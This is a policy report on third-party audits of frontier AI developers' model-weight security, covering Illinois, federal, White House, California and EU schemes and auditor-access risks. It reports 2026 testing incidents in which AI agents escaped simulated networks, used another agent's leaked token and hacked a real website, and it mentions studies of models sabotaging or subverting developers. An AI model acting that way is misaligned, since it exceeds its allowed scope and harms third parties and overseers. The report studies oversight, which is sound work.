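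A developer could also leave theft by a foreign government out of its framework. Frameworks deal with catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must either help someone make a weapon of mass destruction, itself commit a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control. Theft matters under this definition only if the stolen model might later do one of those things. The act does mention how a model is stored, so a careful developer would include theft. But a developer that expected a foreign government to use its model mainly for business or ordinary research might reasonably conclude that it didn't have to.

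The audit would still improve on what California has. Both states prohibit false statements about the framework but excuse those made in good faith. An executive who has read in an audit report that one cluster lacks the promised approvals can no longer claim in good faith that every cluster has them. Failing to follow the framework is itself a violation, with penalties of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. Cooley warns clients that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators". The legislature presumably wanted regulators to use the reports this way, although the copies they receive will be partly redacted.

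The maximum penalty is only 0.6 percent of yearly revenue for the smallest company covered, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. Illinois also copied California's narrow rule on reporting thefts, but shortened the deadline to 72 hours. Under this rule, a developer apparently need not report a theft that hurts nobody. An auditor who found an old theft would apparently have to mention it only if it revealed a departure from the framework or a weakness in internal controls.

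### Two federal bills

In early June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the draft would have the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation certify "independent verification organizations" and would require every developer with more than $500 million in revenue to hire one.

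According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the verifiers would check compliance and judge whether the developer's framework was good enough. They could not be sued for losses caused by a model they had audited, so the draft would not use liability to keep auditors careful. For three years, it would also override state laws on the development of AI models. Under a separate provision, GAO, Congress's audit office, would report on whether existing protections for model weights are sufficient, which the Illinois audit does not cover.

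In July the sponsors turned the part on frontier developers into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, lists six sponsors from both parties. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill, H.R. 9925, went to two House committees on July 23. The bill would create two kinds of outside check.

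| | Compliance audit | Licensed verification |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending in three years | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending in three years |
| Main question | Has the developer substantially complied with its own framework? | Are the framework and the developer's practices adequate? |
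| Who does the work | A third party that the developer hires | A government-licensed organization that the developer hires |
| How often | Every year | Continuously, with a report at least every six months |

The compliance audit in the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) copies much of the Illinois wording, including the ban on financial interests. But the Act would also give auditors access to "materials, records, personnel, systems", so they could interview engineers and do their own search for copies of the weights. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for frameworks, covering the security of "nonpublic" weights among other topics. If those requirements specified the kind of attacker developers must defend against, a developer could no longer pass the audit by promising very little in its framework.

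Licensed verification goes further because the verifier must judge whether a developer's defenses are adequate. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Under that test, a verifier could accept that a state might steal the weights if the model was useful enough. The verifier would also have to estimate both the benefits and the risk with very little data.

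Verifiers would have a reason to report problems. One could lose its license if the models it verified turned out to be inadequately protected against catastrophic risk, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. The Illinois act sets no such penalty for an auditor who misses something. The threat would be weak for theft, though, because a verifier would not lose its license over a theft that went unnoticed. The developer would also still choose its verifier, which could want to keep a client worth years of fees. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says that GAO would report every year on whether verifiers were staying independent of the industry.

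Verifiers would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften it first. The bill is less clear about how much of the compliance audits officials would see. Under one clause, they would get a redacted report, but another would require developers to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything they publish with redactions. If the second clause applies to the audits, a federal official would see findings on weight security that Illinois officials would not. The bill would also require developers to report any theft of weights within 72 hours, whether or not anyone was hurt.

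The largest developers would have to hire a verifier starting one year after the government first licensed one able to take on a client. This avoids requiring a service that doesn't exist yet. But the bill sets no deadline for granting the first license, and if no organization qualified, the developers would never have to hire one.

The bill would also prevent states from imposing audit requirements on catastrophic risk. If Congress passed it late in 2027, it could cancel the Illinois audits just before they began and give developers up to another year to hire a federal auditor. The Illinois act lets a developer satisfy parts of it by following an equivalent federal law, but only if that law also requires independent audits.

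### Support from the developers

OpenAI now supports compulsory audits. In a plan published on June 2, it proposed writing the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then overriding the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). In September its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, endorsed parts of the FRONTIER Act. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that this was the first time OpenAI had backed a federal requirement for outside assessment. The company would benefit from dealing with one federal auditor instead of several state ones, but its support weakens the argument that developers could not cope with audits.

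Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in June and compared frontier models to airplanes, which regulators can ground. He wanted a qualified third party to test models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the others. Theft of the weights is not one of the four, although a stolen model could contribute to all of them.

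### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a two-page accord on September 29, 2026. xAI's parent, SpaceX, appears in later statements. The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

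The companies promised four layers of oversight: internal controls on their models, an internal team that checks that the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses them, and a committee of independent board members that receives the results. As Mascellino describes them, the controls cover what models can do and whether they break into systems they shouldn't, but not whether people can break in and steal the models. A company could therefore keep its promise without protecting its models from theft.

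The accord originally had no dates. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reported that the companies met officials on December 3 and agreed to hire an outside auditor "to monitor model safety" by December 31, 2026. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards for their controls by January 31, 2027, and to aim for a board committee meeting by then.

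The deadline for hiring the auditors therefore falls a month before the deadline for the standards they will audit against. That could work well if the auditors help write the standards, though they would then be judging their own advice. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The published commitments also don't specify who counts as independent, what access the auditor gets, or whether the government or the public will see a report. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with the accounting firm that already does its SOC 2 audit.

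Still, the auditors should start about a year before the Illinois requirement takes effect. If they ask to look at weight security and publish something about how the work went, Illinois will know better what to expect from its own auditors.

### California's bill on voluntary verifiers

California returned to the subject in 2026 with SB 813, a bill by State Senator Jerry McNerney that would create a state commission to write two sets of standards for AI auditors. Minimum standards would cover compliance with existing law, and "advanced safety standards" would describe systems that go beyond what existing law requires. The state could designate the most capable auditors as independent verification organizations, which would be qualified to assess systems against the advanced standards.

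*SB 813* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a July 1 hearing, describes a voluntary scheme. Nobody would be liable merely for failing to meet one of the commission's standards, and the bill does not require developers to hire a verifier. A developer with good security might hire one to stand out from its competitors, while a developer with poor security could choose not to. A positive result would therefore be somewhat informative, provided that the standards were hard to meet and verifiers did not compete by being lenient.

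The commission's seven members would include two from businesses that develop or use AI, but none would have to know about computer security. Its standards would cover AI systems of all kinds, so the theft of frontier models would probably be a small part of its work. The Senate passed the bill 31–7 before it reached the Assembly committee. The bill could take effect only if AB 1405, the bill to register AI auditors, also became law.

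### The EU code of practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for each model and its physical infrastructure. The act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but the cybersecurity requirement applies to these developers whether or not they sign.

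Under the code's safety and security chapter, a developer must set a security goal specifying which attackers its defenses are meant to stop. The goal must cover insiders, outside attackers who don't work for states, and any other attackers the developer expects. A March 2025 draft had set a minimum of RAND's SL3. The final code dropped that reference, so a developer decides for itself whether to include state attackers. A leading developer would struggle to argue that it doesn't expect state attackers, but it could still set a modest goal for defending against them.

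The code then lists safeguards that the developer must adopt or replace with others that achieve the same purpose. They include:

- an internal register of every device and location that stores the weights
- encryption of the weights in storage and in transit
- limits on who and what software can reach the weights, and on how fast data can leave through those connections
- background checks on staff with access
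- red-team tests of the developer's networks and buildings

The register addresses the stray copy in RAND's example, because a server that holds weights but is not listed is a clear violation. An examiner would still have to look for such a server. The code expects developers to bring in outside security reviewers mainly when their own staff lack the expertise to confirm that the goal is met. Developers judge their own expertise, so a confident one could avoid outside review. This gap is surprising because EU law, as Cooley notes, already requires independent audits of the largest online platforms.

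Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which is the relevant one here, and Meta refused to sign.

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents and information, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a developer to fix problems or withdraw a model from the European market. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, 3 percent is $600 million, or 200 times the largest penalty for a single violation in Illinois. Signatories must also report a serious security breach, including theft of the weights, within five days, even if no one has been hurt.

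These powers are better suited to testing a model than to inspecting the company that holds it. Officials can ask for the register of weight locations and the results of red-team tests, and can punish a developer that lies about them. It is less clear whether they could send inspectors into a data center in Texas to check that the register is complete.

| Scheme | Who checks | Against what | For whom |
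|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | An auditor the developer hires | The act's framework and disclosure rules, and the developer's own framework | The developer; the state and the public get a redacted copy |
| Great American AI Act, draft | A licensed verifier the developer hires | The act's rules, and whether the framework is adequate | A federal center, and state attorneys general who opt in |
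| FRONTIER Act audit, proposed | An auditor the developer hires | The developer's framework, subject to federal minimums | The developer; officials and the public get a redacted copy, and the Commerce Department perhaps a full one |
| FRONTIER Act verification, proposed | A licensed verifier the developer hires | Whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk | The Commerce Department and the developer |
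| White House accord, auditors due by December 31, 2026 | An auditor the company hires | Controls the company sets | A committee of the company's board |
| California SB 813, proposed | A verifier the state has designated | A state commission's advanced standards | Whoever asks for the assessment |
| EU code, enforceable duties since August 2026 | The developer, sometimes outside reviewers, and the AI Office | The developer's security goal and the listed safeguards | The AI Office |

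The European and Illinois rules could strengthen each other. A developer that has given the AI Office a security goal will find it awkward to publish a vaguer one in Illinois. If it puts the same goal in its Illinois framework, an outside auditor will have to report every year from 2028 on whether the developer did what it told the AI Office it would do.

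## Graded audits of AI companies, and the risk of letting auditors in

From 2028, an auditor in Illinois will have to state whether a developer followed its own framework, but the act doesn't specify how thorough the audit must be. One auditor might spend three weeks reading documents and another a year inside the company, and both could write "substantially complied". Brundage and colleagues propose a four-step scale, the AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4), that would show readers how much checking supports such a conclusion.

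The paper came out in January 2026 alongside the launch of AVERI, a nonprofit institute founded by Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief (Fortune, 2026). Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organizations that developers might hire for these audits.

### The four levels

| Level | Length | What the auditor can see | What the auditor could still miss | Feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
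|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks | One AI system, through its programming interface; some internal documents; key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Part of the model's inner workings; samples of logs; decision records; past incidents; staff across departments | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment | Early to mid-2026 |
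| AAL-3, high | Several years | Everything, including full model internals and internal messages about security | Deception that involves tampered monitoring or several parties colluding | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Entirely new ways of cheating; hardware compromised before delivery | Possibly late 2027 |

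The methods also change from level to level. An AAL-1 auditor runs tests on the model and reads what the company provides. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests and compares the company's decisions with its written policies. AAL-3 auditors follow major decisions as they happen, and the certification they issue lapses if something important changes. At AAL-4, several teams work independently, and employees can earn a bounty for reporting something the company has hidden.

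The levels differ mainly in whether auditors can catch deception as well as error. AAL-1 auditors take most of the company's statements at face value. AAL-2 auditors gather direct evidence and can catch sloppiness or cherry-picked results, but they still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. AAL-3 auditors should catch most concealment. Only AAL-4 is meant to rule out serious deception by a company with the money and motive to cheat. Brundage and colleagues took the AAL-4 standard from the verification of arms control treaties, and suggest that the United States and China might need it to verify an agreement on AI.

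Deception matters for weight security even if the company is honest. A foreign intelligence service could recruit an administrator to alter the logs without the managers knowing. An AAL-2 auditor who trusted those logs would be fooled just as if the company had falsified them.

An assurance level measures confidence in the auditor's conclusion, not the strength of the company's defenses. An AAL-4 audit could show almost beyond doubt that a developer's security is poor. A customer would therefore want to know both the assurance level and the developer's security level on RAND's scale, for example that an AAL-2 audit had found every safeguard on RAND's SL3 list in place.

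Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

### Boundary mismatch

An auditor can assess a system correctly and still give readers the wrong idea of the company's security. Brundage and colleagues call one cause of this a boundary mismatch. A developer might protect its public product well, with strong logins, limits on requests and monitoring for abuse, while leaving its training systems, weight storage or internal code comparatively exposed. An auditor who examined only the product would correctly report good security, even though a thief would try to steal the weights through the weaker systems.

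SOC 2 reports on AI developers' commercial services carry this risk, as did the FedRAMP review of Microsoft's government cloud. AAL-1 has the same problem, because it covers one AI system and supports only weak conclusions about the rest of the company. AAL-1 may be a reasonable minimum for finding out what a model can do, but a poor one for judging how easily someone could steal the weights.

The proposed remedy is to audit the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. An auditor would need to know what hardware the company has and what it runs there, since a model used only internally may not appear in any public document. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late to catch dangerous behavior that arises during development. They can also come too late to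 prevent theft, because a thief can take a nearly finished model before any outsider has seen it.

### One claim at four levels

Suppose a developer says that no more than 20 employees can copy the weights of its best model, which is RAND's limit for SL3.

An AAL-1 auditor would read the access policy, question the head of security and obtain a signed statement that, say, 18 people have access. This would expose a careless company whose own documents list 45. Otherwise, the auditor could conclude only that the company claims 18 and its documents don't contradict that.

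At AAL-2, the auditor would compare the list with a sample of access logs and ask engineers how they actually move weights between clusters. The auditor might discover that a contractor can also copy the weights, or that 30 engineers share the password to an account that can copy them. But the auditor would probably miss a second copy that the company had forgotten or hidden, like the one in RAND's example, unless the sample happened to include logs from the server holding it.

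An AAL-3 auditor could search any system for unlisted copies. Monitoring software would raise an alert if more than twenty people had permission, and the finding would be suspended until someone had investigated. A company could still defeat the monitoring by feeding the software false data.

AAL-4 auditors would plan for that. They could arrive at a data center unannounced, check the hardware for tampering and compare the results of separate teams. But Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to detect someone carrying weights out of a data center on a USB stick.

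All four auditors would count the people with permission to copy the weights, and an intruder using a stolen login wouldn't change that count. To learn whether the company could stop that intruder, someone would have to attempt the theft. Brundage and colleagues want such adversarial testing to be a core part of security audits, but they say little about breaking into the developer's own network when they describe the four levels. A developer could therefore pay for a demanding audit without learning how its defenses perform under attack.

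### Whether the dates have held

METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models, and Brundage and colleagues counted that review among the first AAL-1 audits. Many outside evaluations were much shorter. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

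AAL-2 seems to have come later than predicted, and only in part. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six people and that Anthropic cannot veto their findings. Such access could support AAL-2 or better, but the work has barely begun.

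OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September.

These arrangements are mostly about how models behave. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), for example, says the consulting firm will test models and their safeguards, but doesn't mention the defenses around the weights. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's specific claims and publish the results. Apollo has in mind claims about models that subvert their developers, but the method would work equally well for a claim about who can copy the weights.

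The dates for the higher levels depended on significant investment starting soon. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years on building up evaluation, but in September Anthropic wrote that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Reaching AAL-3 by early 2027 therefore looks optimistic. Reaching AAL-4 by late 2027 looks even less likely, because it also needs technical tools that researchers had tried only on small models.

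### The auditor as a way in

The more an auditor can see, the more a spy could gain by recruiting the auditor or stealing their login. Suppose each person who can copy the weights has a 1 percent chance per year of being recruited or hacked. With 20 such people, the chance that at least one is compromised in a year is about 18 percent (1 − 0.99²⁰). Adding six auditors with the same access would raise that chance to about 23 percent.

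But if the audit revealed that 60 people could copy the weights, the true risk had been about 45 percent, and the developer could more than halve it by cutting the number to 20 and ending the auditors' access. The auditors also might not need to be able to copy the weights, since checking who can do so only requires reading permission lists and logs. Researchers who study a model's inner workings need deeper access to the model itself, so the danger depends on what the audit is for.

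Outside access has already contributed to a leak. In February 2023, Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including the weights, soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) uses the case as an example of accidental exposure. The paper, written for the British defense institute RUSI, draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Google, which has an interest in how much outsiders can see, supported the project.

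The paper rates how much each type of access adds to each risk. The table gives some of the ratings.

| What the outsider can use or see | Theft of the model | Accidental exposure | Stolen login | Access that outlasts the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answers | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| The model's internals, read-only | High | High | Medium | Not rated |
| Test data and results | Not rated | High | Medium | Not rated |
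| The computing infrastructure | Medium | Medium | High | High |

These ratings are expert judgments, and Hurel and colleagues warn that some of the threats are hypothetical. They were also considering model evaluators, not security auditors. An auditor of weight security would work mostly with the infrastructure in the last row, and the paper describes outsiders' access to it as the hardest to detect and revoke. If nobody closes an auditor's account after the audit, an intruder could use it for years.

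The audit report is also worth stealing. A finding that one cluster has no limit on outgoing data could save a foreign intelligence service months of searching. A firm that audited six developers would have files on the weaknesses of all six, and probably a much smaller security budget than any of them. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators who work for several developers may unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another.

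### The testing accidents of July 2026

Two accidents that summer showed that capable testers can also lose control of their own systems. OpenAI (2026) described both on August 4. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was testing whether AI agents could break into simulated networks, and had given them internet access so they could download tools. The agents went beyond the simulation in 19 cases, two of which involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of these two, the model used an access token that another company's agent had left in public view. The institute noticed unusual data transfers three days after the test began and contained the problem within about an hour. In its own account, UK AISI said it intended to have METR review the incident.

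The other accident happened at Irregular, a private security company. Irregular had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. The made-up name of a target matched a real website, and an OpenAI model broke into the site.

Neither accident exposed any weights, as far as OpenAI reported. But one tester was a government institute and the other a security specialist, so a developer can reasonably ask how well an auditor protects its own computers. OpenAI promised to review its approach in the following weeks, including how it agrees on the scope of a test, handles requests for internet access and decides when a test must stop. It did not announce stricter rules for outside testers.

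### How to limit the risk

Developers can reduce most of these risks while still giving auditors access, as other industries have long done. Brundage and colleagues cite company mergers, in which a "clean team" reads a rival's secrets in a controlled setting and takes no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest.

Auditors can work at the developer's offices on monitored company laptops, so that no files leave the building. Charnock and colleagues also suggest escorts, records of everything the auditor opens, and accounts that expire automatically. LLaMA would have been much harder to leak if the researchers had used it on Meta's machines. Auditors will still remember what they read, but a memory of one weak server is much less useful to a thief than a copy of the weights.

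Background checks on an auditor's staff can exclude people with obvious problems, but they may miss a trained spy, just as they may among a developer's own employees. Hurel and colleagues want developers to assess the auditing organization's security too, before granting it any access.

One auditor could examine the login system and another the network, so that a spy who recruited either one would learn only half of the findings. But the most dangerous routes to the weights often combine weaknesses in different places, and neither auditor would see the whole route. A lead auditor would have to put the findings together, and would then be the best person for a spy to recruit. Still, one or two lead auditors are easier to protect than a whole team.

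The developer's board, and in some cases a regulator, could receive the full report while the public gets a summary. Brundage and colleagues would have the auditor attest that the summary is fair. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company may redact sensitive material, but not a finding merely because it is unfavorable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, was unconvinced. She told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". This is a particular problem for weight security, because almost every unfavorable finding there is also sensitive. A developer and its auditor will disagree about whether to redact some passages, so someone other than the developer should decide.

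Technical methods could let an auditor check a fact without seeing the secrets behind it. In one trial, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute used special hardware that hid the model from the testers and the tests from the company. It worked, but only on small models that Anthropic doesn't sell. A one-way data link could also send a few agreed facts out of a data center, such as how much data had left that day, without giving an intruder a way in.

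Secrecy can also protect a developer from embarrassment, so regulators shouldn't accept it as a reason to refuse an audit altogether. Developers already trust hundreds of their own employees with sensitive systems. A few supervised auditors with read-only access to logs add little to the security risk, and their findings may reduce it by much more.

### Private auditors and government testers

Brundage and colleagues want private organizations to do most of the auditing while governments set standards and discipline bad auditors. They argue that governments struggle to hire enough specialists and to keep up with new models. They also don't want one institution to hold too much power over AI, and governments will already have plenty through regulation and national security policy.

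These arguments are strong for tests of what a model can do, because much of the expertise is in private laboratories and nonprofits. They are weaker for defenses against foreign spies, because intelligence agencies have the most expertise there. A private auditor can check a developer's defenses against spying methods that have become public, but an agency might also know that a rival intelligence service has compromised a particular supplier's equipment or is trying to place people at AI companies.

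Government testers have disadvantages too. An agency may not be able to explain a warning without revealing its source, so it might tell the developer to replace some equipment without saying why. An agency that uses an unpatched flaw for its own spying has a reason to leave that flaw out of its report. The government may also be a large customer of the developer, as the Justice Department was of Microsoft during the FedRAMP review. Foreign customers might doubt a clean report from an American agency, or worry about what else the agency did while it was inside the company.

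A private auditor and a cleared government team could divide the work. The auditor could count accounts and copies of the weights, follow changes through the year and publish a summary. The government team could attack the defenses every year or two and tell the auditor whether it had reached the weights. The public would learn the result but not the method. Brundage and colleagues expect AAL-4 to need something similar, with government involvement and perhaps security clearances for the auditors.

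### The supply of auditors

Audits are probably limited more by a shortage of qualified people than by money. Yearly AAL-2 audits of six developers, at $1 million each, would cost $6 million a year, while Anthropic's planned spending on evaluation averages at least $200 million a year. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because it can't audit a role it doesn't understand. By that standard, an audit of weight security needs people who know AI clusters, chips, login systems, building security and employee vetting.

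Developers currently rely on some of the same organizations. METR works inside Anthropic and is one of OpenAI's four assessors, so a spy who got into METR might learn about two leading developers. Chiodo and Edwards also worry that auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with a company's staff will find it hard to criticize the company. Rotating the auditors regularly would help, but the field has too few people to do it.

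Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors in tiers, with separate endorsements for specialties such as information security, and letting people without accreditation do limited technical work while they learn. Large accounting and consulting firms could supply staff and procedures, and specialist groups could supply knowledge of AI. Security audits are further along because penetration testing is already an established profession, though the lead auditor would have to make sure that the two groups covered every system between them.

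They also suggest training graduate students and other academics, who already have many of the technical skills. This training could quickly increase the number of people who can test a model, but few graduate students know how a foreign intelligence service gets into a data center.
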